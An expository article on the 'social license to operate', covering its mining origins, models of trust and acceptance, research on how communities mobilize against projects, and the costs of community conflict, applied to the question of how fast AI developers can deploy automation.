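# Social license as a constraint on how fast AI developers can deploy automation

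## What a social license to operate is

A social license to operate, usually shortened to "social license", is the continuing, informal acceptance of a project or company by the people it affects, who can withdraw that acceptance. Mining companies made the phrase common around the turn of the century, after learning that a mine with all its government permits could still fail if its neighbors did not accept it. No office issues a social license, and no document proves that a company has one. People in forestry, fish farming, banking and tourism have since borrowed the term, and by 2019 people were also applying it to artificial intelligence.

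For AI, the idea of a social license raises the question of whether people without a formal veto can slow the spread of automation. Almost nobody has a legal right to stop a company from training an AI model or an employer from buying one, but many people can withhold land, labor, purchases or votes. A group's leverage is the loss it can impose by doing so, and a company that faces nobody with leverage can ignore social license.

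Residents without a veto over a project have sometimes persuaded a government to stop it. The consultancy Deloitte opens a 2020 article on AI with the story of three friends on a farm in New South Wales, Australia, who saw a drilling rig going up on a neighbor's land across the valley. They had never heard of coal seam gas, but they helped start a movement against it. In 2014 the state government suspended gas exploration licenses in the area, and by 2015 it had bought back a license covering 500,000 hectares.

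### Where the term came from

The phrase "social license to operate" is usually credited to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, who used it at a World Bank meeting in March 1997. The year before, waste from one of the company's mines in the Philippines had buried a village in toxic mud. According to *Why AI Needs a Social License* (Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills, 2022), Cooney said that communities would show little hesitation in shutting down a mining company that had lost its license. He was warning about business risk more than making a moral claim. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) adds that mines had long dealt with their neighbors out of public view, and that modern communications gave those neighbors new ways to damage a company's finances and reputation.

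The phrase is older than Cooney's speech. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'*, searched newspapers, theses and conference papers and found three uses between May and August 1996. One is in a doctoral thesis about colleges and one is in a speech by a regional director of Shell. In the third, the head of National Australia Bank worried that banks had only a tenuous hold on their licence. All three used the phrase in passing, as if it were already familiar. "Licence to operate", without the "social" but with the same meaning, appears throughout a British inquiry into the future of the company that the Royal Society of Arts held from 1993 to 1995. Its program director told Vanclay that he had picked up the idea in 1992 from a former managing director of BP, who considered it common in the extractive industries. So Cooney did not coin the phrase,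 but the idea may well have come from mining and oil. Vanclay never found out who coined it.

People applied the idea of a social license to jobs almost as early as they applied it to mines. Vanclay found a May 1998 letter to the *Sydney Morning Herald* whose writer observed that society already restricts the license of firms that pollute or sell dangerous products, and argued that it could properly do the same to executives whose actions "throw people out of work".

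### Permits, consent and polls

A legal permit comes from an authority with the power to grant it, has conditions and a date, and can be defended in court. But it does not protect a company whose neighbors have turned against it. *Social license to operate* (Glückler and Gutiérrez, 2025) illustrates this with the case of Esquel, Argentina, where residents wanted to read the environmental impact assessment for a planned mine. The provincial government refused, saying the document was too technical for them. In a 2003 referendum, 81% voted against the project. The vote was not binding, but mining stopped, and the province later banned open-pit mines. Public opposition becomes law often enough that legal and social license are hard to separate in practice. *Government Approval Not Enough, Businesses Need Social License*, by John Morrison of the Institute for Human Rights and Business, quotes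 a mining veteran who says that a company without broad local support will not get its legal license in the first place.

Free, prior and informed consent is a right, chiefly of Indigenous peoples, to accept or refuse a project before it begins, knowing the facts and free from coercion. Some writers define social license as that same right. The two are better kept separate, because a community has the right even if it has no power to obstruct a project, whereas a social license in Cooney's sense depends on what people are able to do. Poor, divided or marginal communities may reject a project but have no way to enforce their refusal, which Stuart and colleagues regard as a serious fault in the pragmatic version of the concept.

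A social license is also different from favorable polls. Surveys have long found broad public support for wind power, even as developers meet stiff resistance in the places where they want to put turbines. Polls weight every respondent equally, but a few hundred people who live next to a project and care intensely about it can decide whether it goes ahead. Unfavorable polls can also mislead, because a majority that tells pollsters it dislikes AI may never act on that view.

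Silence does not amount to a license either. Glückler and Gutiérrez describe communities that keep quiet out of fear, as in the Colombian mining region of Cesar, where paramilitaries murdered and displaced residents. Other communities keep quiet because they do not know what a project will do to them, or because they depend on it for their living and see no alternative. Ignorance and dependence both seem likely with AI. A job applicant may not know that software ranked the applications, and an employee who dislikes a new system may have nowhere else to work.

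### The pyramid

The best-known model of how a social license varies in strength is a four-level pyramid that the mining consultants Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier set out in 2011. A threshold separates each level from the next.

At the base, people withhold the license or have withdrawn it. To rise from there, a company must cross the threshold of legitimacy, which means that people see it following local norms, including the law, customs and unwritten rules about how a newcomer should behave. The British government failed at this threshold in August 2020, when it used an algorithm to grade school leavers. It had the authority to do so, but students and parents could not see how the algorithm had determined the grades. After loud protests, the government told universities to ignore those grades, according to Candelon and colleagues.

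Acceptance is the level above legitimacy, where people tolerate the project, perhaps without enthusiasm. The same article gives the example of the German delivery company DHL, which installed an AI system to decide which pallets could go underneath others in its cargo planes. At first the system did worse than experienced loaders. As it improved, fewer pallets got damaged and the work went faster, and the employees gave it what the article calls grudging acceptance.

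The threshold between acceptance and approval is credibility, which means that people believe what the company tells them. Thomson and Boutilier expected credibility to come from formal negotiation, in which the two sides agree who is responsible for what. People who approve of a project support it. Trust, the last threshold, is defined here as a willingness to risk loss through what another party does. The level above it is psychological identification, where residents see the project as partly their own, usually after years of working with the company and going through difficulties together.

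The model is a practitioners' tool, and its order is probably too neat. Stuart and colleagues, who reviewed several dozen accounts of how people arrive at these judgments, doubt that the process is linear, and survey researchers have since tried to measure what produces trust. Different groups can also be at different levels at once. A town council may approve of a mine that farmers downstream reject. The lowest threshold matters most for the pace of automation, because a company can build and sell a great deal while people merely tolerate it. Some ethicists object that an operation needs respect or trust before anyone should call it legitimate. That may be right as a moral standard, but many mines have run for decades without either.

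### Objections to the idea

In *The Three Pitfalls of Social Licence*, the Montreal Economic Institute complains that a developer cannot know who grants a social license or how to obtain it. Brian Lee Crowley, who ran the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, made the same point by asking where one applies and which forms to use. Breakey (2023), in *The Social Licence to Operate*, adds that groups may disagree, as when international campaigners oppose local residents, or families desperate for jobs oppose people who want the river left alone. Breakey replies that fairness and integrity are vague too, and that community members seem to understand "social license" easily enough. That is true, but it does not help a developer much. A developer would do better to drop the idea of a single license with a single issuer. A project faces many groups with different norms, and a company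 can at least find out which of them object and what each could do about it.

Nobody can name the day on which a community granted or withdrew its license, so explanations that rely on a lost license can become circular. If the only sign of the loss is that the project stopped, citing the loss doesn't explain why it stopped. The model of Stuart and colleagues can avoid this problem because it separates people's judgments from their actions and from what happens to the project. People may condemn a project without affecting it, because they keep quiet or lack power, and a project may halt for unrelated reasons. Showing that refusal stopped a project therefore requires evidence of the judgment, of an action that followed from it, and of a link between that action and the outcome. The same evidence is needed for AI, where a company may cancel a building because its financing fell through and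 opponents may still claim the victory.

Critics also argue that companies use the idea to manage dissent. Glückler and Gutiérrez cite Owen and Kemp, who argued in 2013 that the mining industry's reliance on risk management limits its ability to give communities a real part in decisions. On this view, a company works out how much opposition it can survive, holds a town hall meeting, and announces that it has a social license. In 2024 the engineering consultancy WSP found little evidence that discussion of social license had changed how companies plan their projects. Breakey concedes most of this and adds that a company with this outlook doesn't need to hold a license, only to avoid losing one in a way that costs it money. Still, the term arose because communities could already disrupt mines, and a company cannot remove that power by declaring that it has their support.

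Business critics worry about the reverse abuse, and *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019) argues that opponents threaten the rule of law when they treat the outcome of a lawful review as worthless until they have agreed to it. Communities can be misinformed or selfish, and a noisy minority can pass for the whole. But companies can also capture the regulators that oversee them, and informal refusal is sometimes the only recourse people have left. In *The Normativity of Social Licence* (2023), the philosopher Tim Dare separates two claims that both camps confuse. Whether a community accepts a practice is a question of fact, and the answer does not by itself settle whether the practice ought to go ahead. Whether refusal can slow automation is also a factual question, which can be answered without deciding whether the people refusing are right.

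### From mines to AI

People were applying the term to AI by January 2019, when the AI Forum's *Policy Directions for AI in New Zealand* (2019) called for a continuing public conversation about "the social licence for AI". The same year, Ted Hewitt, the head of a Canadian research funding agency, called for research on the limits of that license, citing Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops as a warning. The World Economic Forum (2020) then made obtaining such a license one aim of a project with New Zealand's government, and Deloitte discussed the comparison with mining at length. Candelon and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, whom writers often credit with applying the term to AI, published *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a ‘Social License’* in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2021 and two more articles in February 2022. By 2026, executives of AI companies were using the phrase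 too.

Candelon and colleagues usefully define a social license for AI as a common perception in society that a company has the right to use AI for specific purposes in the markets where it operates. They say it depends on whether people find the algorithms fair and explainable, think the benefits at least match the drawbacks, and trust the company to take responsibility for its systems' decisions. They also insist that business must win society's "explicit approval", but this is a stricter requirement than their own evidence supports, because DHL managed with grudging acceptance.

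A larger gap in their article is that it treats "companies" that use AI as one group, when two kinds are involved. AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable of their time. Deployers are the employers, agencies and firms that use AI in place of people or alongside them. A mine's neighbors confront the same company that digs the hole. But a call center worker who loses a job to software confronts an employer, which may have bought the software from any of several developers and could switch to another. If the staff force that employer to hold back, the developer loses part of one customer's business. Whose consent matters also depends on how the AI is used. According to an article in Corporate Board Member, self-driving cars need the approval of drivers, several levels of government and civil society, while a tool that raises productivity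 at work may need only that of employees, shareholders and possibly unions.

Public refusal affects developers most directly at the data centers where their models run. These large buildings full of computers need land, power and usually local permission. Many belong to hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta that run very large cloud data centers, so neighbors who object to a building may be dealing with a developer's supplier. In the workplace, deployers face resistance from staff who bargain over a system or refuse to work with it. Laws can bind both developers and deployers, and voters can press for them without living near a data center or belonging to a union.

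The idea of a social license assumes that people continue to have something worth withholding. As AI replaces the human participation that the economy, culture and the state depend on, people could lose influence over all three. This loss, called gradual disempowerment, would also take away their means of refusal. If people find no earlier way to refuse, there could be a late and severe backlash, meaning organized public demands for punitive or restrictive action rather than disapproval in polls.

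## How people come to accept or fight a project

To stop a project, people have to come to think badly of it and then act on that opinion together. The second step doesn't necessarily follow from the first, though writers on social license often write as if a community that dislikes a mine will sooner or later organize against it. Researchers have mostly studied the two steps separately. Some survey people who live near mines to learn how they judge them. Others study mobilization, the process by which people organize for joint action, by comparing places and counting what the residents did, and they find less action than most people would guess.

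### How trust leads to acceptance

In 2014, the Australian researchers Kieren Moffat and Airong Zhang published a statistical model of the first step. In the model, people's trust in a mining company depends on the harm they see the mine doing to their town, particularly to social infrastructure such as housing and local services. It also depends on how much contact they have with the company, how good that contact is, and procedural fairness, which is people's judgment that they were heard and that the decision was made fairly, whatever its outcome. Trust affects whether they accept the mine.

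Moffat and Zhang tested the model with path analysis, which fits several regressions together and gives each link a number, the path coefficient. To use invented numbers, suppose that people who rate their contact with the company one standard deviation (the usual spread of answers) better also trust it 0.4 standard deviations more, and that a rise of one standard deviation in trust goes with a rise of 0.5 standard deviations in acceptance. The effect of good contact through trust is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations. If contact has no further effect on acceptance once the analysis accounts for trust, trust "mediates" the effect, meaning that good contact helps only because it makes people trust the company.

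Stuart and colleagues summarize Moffat and Zhang's results as showing that procedural fairness mattered more to people than the mine's effects on social infrastructure. This may be because fair treatment builds trust. The finding is encouraging for companies, which can often change how they treat people more easily than they can change a mine's effects on a town. But the comparison covers only crowded housing and strained services, so it doesn't show that people would forgive a poisoned river because the hearings were fair.

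In the master's thesis *On granting a social license to operate*, Kleene (2020) criticized how Moffat and Zhang had measured impacts and repeated their test near a mine in southern Portugal. The original model held up there. Kleene then separated good effects from bad ones, reasoning that a mine can bring a town plenty of both, and found that the good effects had more influence. Kleene also distinguished integrity-based trust, the belief that a company keeps to a set of principles, from competence-based trust, the belief that it has the skill to do what it promises. Each kind of trust passed on different effects. The finding about good effects needs more support, because the data came from a consultancy project and covered a single mine.

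The order of importance was different in a survey in the Brazilian Amazon. *Social licence to operate model* (França Pimenta et al., 2021) found that environmental protection was a significant source of trust and acceptance there. Distributional fairness (how fairly a project shares its benefits and costs) and the company's relationship with residents also helped. Trust seems to matter in all of these places, but its sources vary with what people depend on and what they fear.

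The links may not run in only one direction. Stuart and colleagues point out that trust also affects how fair people think a process was and how they rate their contact with the company. Two neighbors can leave the same public meeting disagreeing about whether the company really listened because they arrived with different opinions of it. Path analysis estimates the strength of the links a researcher has drawn, but it cannot by itself show which way they run. Researchers also disagree about whether trust is necessary. Boutilier and Thomson, who devised the pyramid model, argued that a company can obtain a license without it if people gain enough economically. Both sides may be right about different people, since somebody who lives beside a mine has more reason to care about the money than somebody 100 miles away.

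### How people form the judgment

Moffat and Zhang's model starts with impressions people already have. Stuart and colleagues, a group at the University of East Anglia, start earlier. In their account, people take in information, form perceptions from it, process those perceptions with more or less effort, and reach a judgment.

Residents who hear of a plan for a gas terminal may go to the company's meeting, but they will probably learn more from neighbors, newspapers and officials. Courts, regulators and the media are especially influential because people treat their verdicts as a guide to what is acceptable. A legal permit counts for less where people consider the rules behind it too lax, as Dumbrell and colleagues (2021) note. Bad news also has more influence than good news, and it can change how people behave even when they distrust its source.

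Residents form an impression of the terminal from all this, and also of what everybody else thinks about it. How they then reach an opinion depends on how much effort they want to spend. The easiest way is to adopt whatever opinion seems most common, and Stuart and colleagues expect most people to do this as long as conditions are stable. With a little more effort, people put the company in a familiar category. They may decide that it is "one of us," that it is like every other gas company, or that it behaved badly in the next county. A firm can therefore suffer for the conduct of unrelated companies. Only people with the time and motivation evaluate the project itself.

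If most people are copying what they take to be the majority, opinion in a town could look settled for years and then shift quickly. A few people openly changing sides, or one critical court ruling, might persuade many residents that the consensus had changed. This follows from Stuart and colleagues' account, though they don't draw the conclusion themselves, and it is a reason to be careful with surveys taken during quiet periods.

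People's final judgment of a project depends on whether it seems legitimate and whether they trust the company behind it. A project can seem legitimate because people take it for granted or think it inevitable, because they gain from it, or because they think it is right. They judge whether it is right by its consequences and by the procedure behind it, and procedure matters most when nobody can yet observe the consequences. Trust depends on whether people believe the company is competent, means well and keeps its word, and on how much they stand to lose. The more vulnerable they feel, the more confidence in the company they need before they will take the risk. They feel more vulnerable when the regulator seems weak or too favorable to developers.

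People who have reached a negative judgment then decide whether to express it. They weigh what they might suffer, from official sanctions to the coldness of their neighbors, against the chance of changing anything. This helps explain why people are more likely to reject a project before the authorities approve it, when they can still influence the decision and objecting carries relatively little risk. Someone who holds the same opinion five years later, when the project is already operating, has less reason to voice it.

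Stuart and colleagues left testing this account to later work, but research on how people judge organizations in general supports several parts of it.

### Scoring the license

Surveys usually score a social license by asking people how far they agree with statements about a company and averaging the answers. In *From Metaphor to Management Tool*, Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) described a questionnaire for mining that they had been developing since 2009 and had validated in Australia, Bolivia, Mexico and the United States. Their factor analysis, a method for finding which answers tend to rise and fall together, suggested four factors that a mine's managers could work on. They thought the factor companies neglected most was helping to bring about a fairer social contract in the region.

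A made-up case shows both how such a score works and what it can hide. A survey near a planned quarry asks people to rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): the company listens, it keeps its promises, the quarry will benefit the area, and I can live with it. Someone who answers 3, 4, 4 and 5 scores 4.0. Suppose 90 townspeople average 4.0, and ten farmers who draw water downstream average 1.5. The score for the whole area is then

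(90 × 4.0 + 10 × 1.5) ÷ 100 = 3.75

which is comfortably above the neutral point of 3. But if the only access road to the quarry crosses the farmers' land, the company should worry far more about the 1.5. Scoring each group separately would bring their objection to light, but none of the four statements asks what a group could do about it.

### How rarely people organize

Most research on social movements starts with a movement that happened, often a famous one. Researchers who study only these cases will find a threat or an opportunity behind nearly all of them, and will miss the places where the same threat led to nothing. The sociologist Doug McAdam and his colleague Hilary Boudet tried to avoid this mistake in *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012), which compares 20 American communities that faced proposals for large energy projects, all risky enough to the environment to require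 a formal federal review. They chose the communities because of the threat, regardless of how people had responded.

A movement arose in only one of the 20 communities, and McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, calls even that one short-lived and very tame. Of the 28 protests McAdam and Boudet counted, 24 took place there. Nobody was arrested or hurt, and nobody damaged property. In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as good because it would bring jobs and business.

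These figures probably understate total opposition. Residents can oppose a project without protesting, by suing, filling a hearing room or voting, as the people of Esquel did when they rejected their mine in a referendum. The projects also date from 2000 to 2005, before social media made it easy to find other people with the same complaint. Even so, the result suggests that a serious local threat does not normally produce a fight. McAdam acknowledges that fights over homeless shelters, incinerators and rail lines are common in American life, but they can be common even if only a small share of proposals provoke them. If one proposal in 20 met organized resistance, 1,000 proposals would still produce 50 local movements, and newspapers would report on those.

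An older experiment, which McAdam describes, suggests why so many people do nothing. In work published in 1982, William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina paid members of the public to join what they advertised as group discussions of community standards. The organizers told each of the 33 groups that an oil company was taking a gas station away from its owner on moral grounds, and that the group's videotaped discussion would help set the standards for judging him. The man in charge pressed participants harder and harder to make statements in the company's favor. By the end, they could see that the company was using them to win its case. Slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted.

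The injustice was equally plain to all the groups, so it cannot explain why some resisted and others went along. The resisters shared an account of the situation as a wrong, which Gamson and colleagues called an injustice frame. They also needed some sense of themselves as a group, which is hard for strangers to develop in an afternoon.

In McAdam's general explanation of how movements begin, something disrupts normal life, and people have to interpret it together as a threat or an opportunity. They then have to turn an existing group to the new purpose, because creating one from nothing is much harder. Finally, they have to do something out of the ordinary. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black ministers told their congregations that Christian duty now included staying off the segregated buses. The churches already had members, meeting places and respected leaders. Observers had often described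 the Black church as conservative before then, so the ministers' role was to change what membership required. McAdam suspects there might have been no movement in Montgomery if they had merely urged people to write letters.

McAdam thinks opportunity matters more than threat for poor or excluded groups. They live with threats every day, so one more rarely moves them to act. They are more likely to organize when political or economic change makes their opponents vulnerable or newly willing to listen.

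The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the count of protests. Only one of the 20 communities developed a movement, so the comparison can show that objective risk predicts very little, but it gives almost no basis for deciding which other conditions made the difference. McAdam acknowledges that there is hardly any research on the takeover of existing groups, and offers only "informed speculation" that the messenger's standing matters more than the message.

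Local resistance can stop or delay a project. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) mapped 649 cases of resistance to fossil and low-carbon energy projects and found that more than a quarter of the projects had been canceled, suspended or delayed. Because the paper included only projects that people had resisted, its findings give an idea of how organized opponents fare but not of how often people organize.

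### How planners choose quiet places

Some planners look for sites where people are unlikely to object. In *Site Fights*, the political scientist Daniel Aldrich used evidence from close to 500 municipalities in Japan to study where the authorities had put nuclear power plants, dams and airports. He found that planners sought out acquiescent and unorganized communities to minimize conflict.

In a working paper on the same question, Aldrich (2005) used about 500 observations of villages and towns since the Second World War. The authorities favored places with few pressure groups likely to oppose a facility and more that would support it, especially over the long term. A facility was also more likely where there was a powerful local politician or where employment in farming and fishing was getting worse. Once a town had accepted one facility, adding others there was far easier than starting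 somewhere new.

Aldrich (2008), in *Location, location, location*, also found that after planners chose a site, the state was less likely to finish the project where civil society, meaning the associations that people form outside government and business, was stronger. The effect may be larger than it looks, because planners who usually avoid well-organized towns presumably pick one only when it has some other advantage, such as a mayor who badly wants the airport.

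The Japanese findings also suggest a limit to the American ones. If energy companies choose sites as Japanese planners did, they picked some of McAdam and Boudet's communities because those communities were unlikely to protest. The count would still be a fair guide to how often people fight the projects that companies propose, but a poor guide to what happens when an industry grows so fast that it runs out of such places. It is uncertain how far the Japanese pattern applies elsewhere, since Aldrich studied state agencies, and a private company that needs a particular ore body or pipeline has less freedom to choose its sites.

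### What should raise or lower resistance

Several predictions follow from experience with mines, dams and power projects. None of them depends on the kind of project, so they can apply to AI too.

- Where two projects do similar harm, the one whose approval people consider unfair should meet more resistance. If fairness made no difference once harm was equal, Moffat and Zhang's model would be in serious trouble.
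- Local gains that people can see, such as jobs, should lower resistance. Promised gains should do so only where people trust the company to deliver them.
- Resistance should be strongest before approval and weaker once a project is running.
- Places with established associations, and with respected leaders who object, should organize more often than places where equally unhappy people don't know each other. They should also stop more projects.
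- A town that already has one such facility should resist a second one less, unless the first did damage or its owner broke promises.
- A newcomer should meet more resistance where other firms in its industry have behaved badly, even if its own record is clean.
- An industry that can pick its sites should meet little resistance at first, and more as it moves into better-organized places.

Dislike alone should produce very little resistance. People who dislike a project must also see it as a shared wrong, have a group through which to act, expect that acting will change something, and think the risk worth taking. If each of these four conditions held independently in half of all unhappy communities, only one community in 16 would organize. The one-half figure is hypothetical, and in reality the conditions tend to occur together, because a strong association also gives people hope of winning.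 But the example shows how dislike can be widespread while resistance is rare. If a national campaign then supplied one of the missing conditions everywhere, the share of communities that organize would double, even if nobody's opinion of the project got worse.

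## What community conflict costs mines and energy projects

Organized resistance to a mine or power project is rare, but it can be very expensive for the owner, mostly because it causes delay. *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014) tries to estimate what conflict with local communities costs companies, using 45 interviews and published information on 50 long or serious disputes around mines. The interviewees came mainly from mining, oil and gas companies, but also from banks, law firms and industry bodies.

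Opponents blockaded the project in half of those disputes. People died in 21 of them, and 15 led to the project being suspended or abandoned. The disputes tended to start with campaigns and with complaints to companies, governments or courts, and turn into physical protest later, so managers usually had some warning.

### Where the money goes

Interviewees most often mentioned the cost of production lost to delay. Several reported that a mine costing $3 billion to $5 billion to build had lost roughly $20 million in net present value for each week that conflict held up production. Net present value is what a project's future income is worth today, minus what the project costs. Franks and colleagues compared this with the published accounts of a Latin American mine, where a nine-month delay during construction in 2010 added $750 million to the project's costs, or about $19 million a week.

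The two figures agree, but they may not measure the same thing. The Latin American figure covers additional project costs, while the $20 million comes largely from lost sales, according to Environmental Peacebuilding's *Costs of Company-Community Conflict in the Extractive Sector*, which summarizes a companion report. A mine that opens late has usually postponed its sales rather than lost them, since the ore is still in the ground. The $20 million figure also describes some of the largest projects in the industry, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary mine.

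Some interruptions cost far less. A halt to early exploration costs about $10,000 a day in wages and camp expenses, and a halt to advanced drilling up to $50,000. A week-long blockade of an energy project's supply route in a Middle Eastern country cost the project $20,000 a day. Elsewhere, a conflict that shut down a few power lines stopped an entire operation, which cost $750,000 a day. The cost seems to depend more on what opponents can interrupt than on how many of them there are.

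Interviewees thought the greatest costs came from projects that companies could not pursue, expand or sell. The owners of the Esquel mine in Argentina wrote off $379 million in 2006, three years after residents voted against it, and gave up reserves they had valued at $1.33 billion. At Quellaveco in Peru, where farmers feared for their water, Anglo American agreed to draw water from other sources and restore the river after mining. The redesign helped raise the estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion.

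Companies most often overlooked the cost of senior managers' time. One company assumed that the manager of an asset should spend 5% of the working week on risks involving local people and other outside groups, but in one Asia-Pacific country the actual figure was 35% to 50%. In other companies, assets that brought in a tenth of the income or less took up more than 80% of senior managers' time.

Few companies add up all these costs. One that did examined a dozen projects, scaled up the results, and estimated more than $6 billion over two years, a double-digit percentage of its annual operating profit. But that figure covers all "nontechnical" risks, including slow permits and national politics, so local conflict accounts for an unknown part of it. Some interviewees also had a reason to favor high estimates, since they said knowing the costs would help show the value of community relations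 staff. Franks and colleagues describe their work as exploring relationships rather than testing them, and their figures are best treated as informed estimates.

### The arithmetic of delay

Delay costs money even when no workers stand idle, because income is worth less the later it arrives. Companies work out how much less with a discount rate, roughly the yearly return they could earn by investing elsewhere. At a rate of 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 today. If a project is worth $100 million today when it starts on time, and everything about it then moves back a year, it is worth

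$100 million ÷ 1.10 = $90.9 million

and the owner has lost about 9%. More generally, a delay of *n* years at a discount rate *r* destroys a share of the present value equal to

1 − 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ

At 10%, that comes to 17% for two years and 38% for five.

The loss in dollars depends on how much the owner has already spent. A hypothetical mine that costs $4 billion to build and then brings in income worth $5 billion has a net present value of $1 billion, assuming for simplicity that construction takes no time. If opponents delay it for a year before construction, the owner postpones both the spending and the income, and loses about 9% of $1 billion, or $91 million. If they delay it for a year after the owner has spent the $4 billion, the loss is about 9% of $5 billion, or $455 million, which is nearly half the mine's net present value.

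That is still only about $8.7 million a week. For postponement alone to cost $20 million a week at the same discount rate, the mine's future income would have to be worth more than $11 billion. The interviewees were probably thinking of exceptionally rich mines, or including other costs such as idle crews and equipment.

Delay hurts a mine's owner most after the mine is built, but opponents are less likely to stop the project then. An owner who has spent $4 billion has far more to lose by leaving, and will usually pay, litigate or ask the government for help instead. Franks and colleagues found that conflicts that led to suspension or abandonment had disproportionately taken effect during feasibility studies or construction. Companies facing early conflict were more likely to withdraw or redesign the project. Those facing it later tended to adapt the design or add social programs, which compensate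 people for harm without reducing it.

### What investors pay for local support

The chief operating officer of a gold mining company told the business scholars Witold Henisz, Sinziana Dorobantu and Lite Nartey about two mines with the same amount of gold, extraction costs and gold price. One was worth about ten times as much as the other because it had local support. The scholars' 2014 paper, *Spinning Gold*, tests whether investors in general place a higher value on mines with local support.

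The researchers followed 26 gold mines between 1993 and 2008. The 19 companies that owned them were all listed in Toronto and had no more than three mines each, so news about one mine could visibly move the company's value. For each mine, the researchers estimated the value of the gold from the reserves, the extraction cost and the gold price. They also coded more than 50,000 events in press reports by who did what to whom, on a scale from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for close cooperation. Each mine's score for outside support was the average of the events involving the company over two years, with recent events counting for more. A second index measured how hard it was for the national government to change policy abruptly.

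The researchers modeled a company's market value as the value of its gold multiplied by the chance that mining will go ahead on schedule. Before they adjusted for that chance, investors appeared to value the companies at 72% less than their gold. When they used the two indexes to estimate the chance, the unexplained discount fell to between 13% and 37%, depending on the calculation. A 2011 draft of the paper shows the effect of each index. Investors paid 28 cents for each additional dollar of gold before any adjustment, 52 cents after adjustment for outside support alone, 46 cents after adjustment for political risk alone, and between 63 and 86 cents after both.

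Popular accounts have overstated the result. Henisz wrote in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Mining for Stakeholder Cooperation* that good relations with outside groups were worth twice as much as the gold. Franks and colleagues attributed two-thirds of the companies' market value to how they dealt with such groups. Both claims probably come from comparing 28 cents with 86 cents, but the 86 cents also reflects national political risk.

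Part of the increase may also be arithmetical. Multiplying the gold's value by a score below one raises the cents paid per adjusted dollar even if the score contains no information. If every mine had scored 0.5, the 28 cents would have become 56.

The order of events is better evidence that support affects value. A company's earlier market value did not predict its later support, and large additions to gold reserves did not turn people against a mine. Support is therefore unlikely to have risen simply because share prices did. A change of management could still have improved both a mine and its relations with its neighbors. In later work, Dorobantu, Henisz and Nartey argue that goodwill built up beforehand also protects a company's value when trouble starts.

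A single dispute threatens less of a company's value when the company has many other assets. In 2014, the bank Credit Suisse cut its valuation of the Australian energy company AGL by 2.9% because local opposition to fracking threatened to delay approval of a gas project.

### How often people fight, and how often they win

Opponents stop or delay a substantial minority of the projects they fight. In the disputes that Franks and colleagues collected, 30% of projects were suspended or abandoned. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures*, which also counted delays, put the share at more than a quarter. Its cases came from the Environmental Justice Atlas, an online database, and included 371 fossil fuel projects and 278 low-carbon ones, most of them dams. *Protestas contra proyectos energéticos “marrones” y “verdes”* (Temper, Avila and colleagues, 2021) reports killings in 10% of the cases and finds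 that low-carbon projects reproduced the violence of fossil fuel ones.

In *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023) measured how often people opposed wind farms. Like McAdam and Boudet, they started from a list of projects, in this case wind farms between 2000 and 2016. They searched almost 36,000 news articles for protests, lawsuits, attempts to pass restrictive laws, and hostile letters to the editor, and counted a project as opposed only if at least three articles described opposition. By that standard, people opposed 197 of 1,184 projects in the United States (17%) and 41 of 231 in Canada (18%). The rate rose over time, to about one project in five between 2009 and 2016.

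This rate is higher than McAdam and Boudet's one movement in 20 communities, but a lawsuit or a few letters is much less than a movement. Where newspapers gave the size of a protest, the median was 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada. Opposition varied widely by region, reaching 31% of projects in the northeastern United States and 37% in Ontario. Larger projects met more opposition, and American projects with some community ownership met less. These are correlations, and Stokes and colleagues did not measure how fairly developers had treated residents.

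Nilson, Hoen and Rand (2024) surveyed 123 people at 62 American wind and solar companies for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers Report*. Respondents estimated that their companies had canceled at least 30% of the projects for which they had filed siting applications in the previous five years. They named local ordinances, grid connections and community opposition as the leading causes. When opposition delayed a project, the delay averaged about 11 months for solar and 14 months for wind. At a 10% discount rate, postponing a whole project for that long would reduce its present value by about 8% for solar and 10% for wind.

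Developers lost an average of more than $2 million in unrecoverable costs on each canceled solar project and more than $7.5 million on each canceled wind project. These losses were much smaller than the write-off at Esquel, partly because two-thirds of the cancellations came during permitting, before construction. But they far exceeded what developers spent on talking to residents, which averaged $700 per megawatt of capacity on successful solar projects, or $70,000 for a 100-megawatt plant. Spending another $70,000 would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing $2 million by four percentage points. Most developers who would have handled a canceled project differently wished they had started talking to the community earlier, though two thought that an early start had given opponents time to organize.

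*Local opposition to renewables a growing barrier to CO2 goals* (Tomich, 2024) describes a survey in which 80% of respondents expected opposition to hinder decarbonization. Only 19% of the eligible people answered, and those who had suffered from opposition may have been more likely to reply.

### What the counts leave out

A database of conflicts leaves out projects that went ahead without one, so it can't show how often opposition stops projects in general. If companies propose 1,000 wind farms, residents fight 170 of them, and a quarter of those fights succeed, opponents stop about 43 projects. That is 25% of the contested projects but about 4% of all proposals. The 17% opposition rate comes from North American wind farms and the 25% from energy conflicts around the world, some of which ended only in delay, so the example illustrates the problem and does not estimate the true rate.

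Other collections have the same limit. *Network effects in environmental justice struggles* covers 346 mining conflicts, and *Conflicted transitions* covers 130 cases of opposition to energy infrastructure. Even among conflicts, researchers are more likely to hear of long, violent or successful ones. Franks and colleagues chose their 50 cases partly by how much published information they could find.

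Studying only successful campaigns makes it even harder to learn what works. In *Fighting fossil fuels*, Troidl, Llavero Pasquina and Tille use interviews about 70 successful campaigns to look for the strategies behind them. Even if 60 of the 70 had gone to court, that wouldn't show that lawsuits help campaigns win, because losing campaigns might have gone to court just as often.

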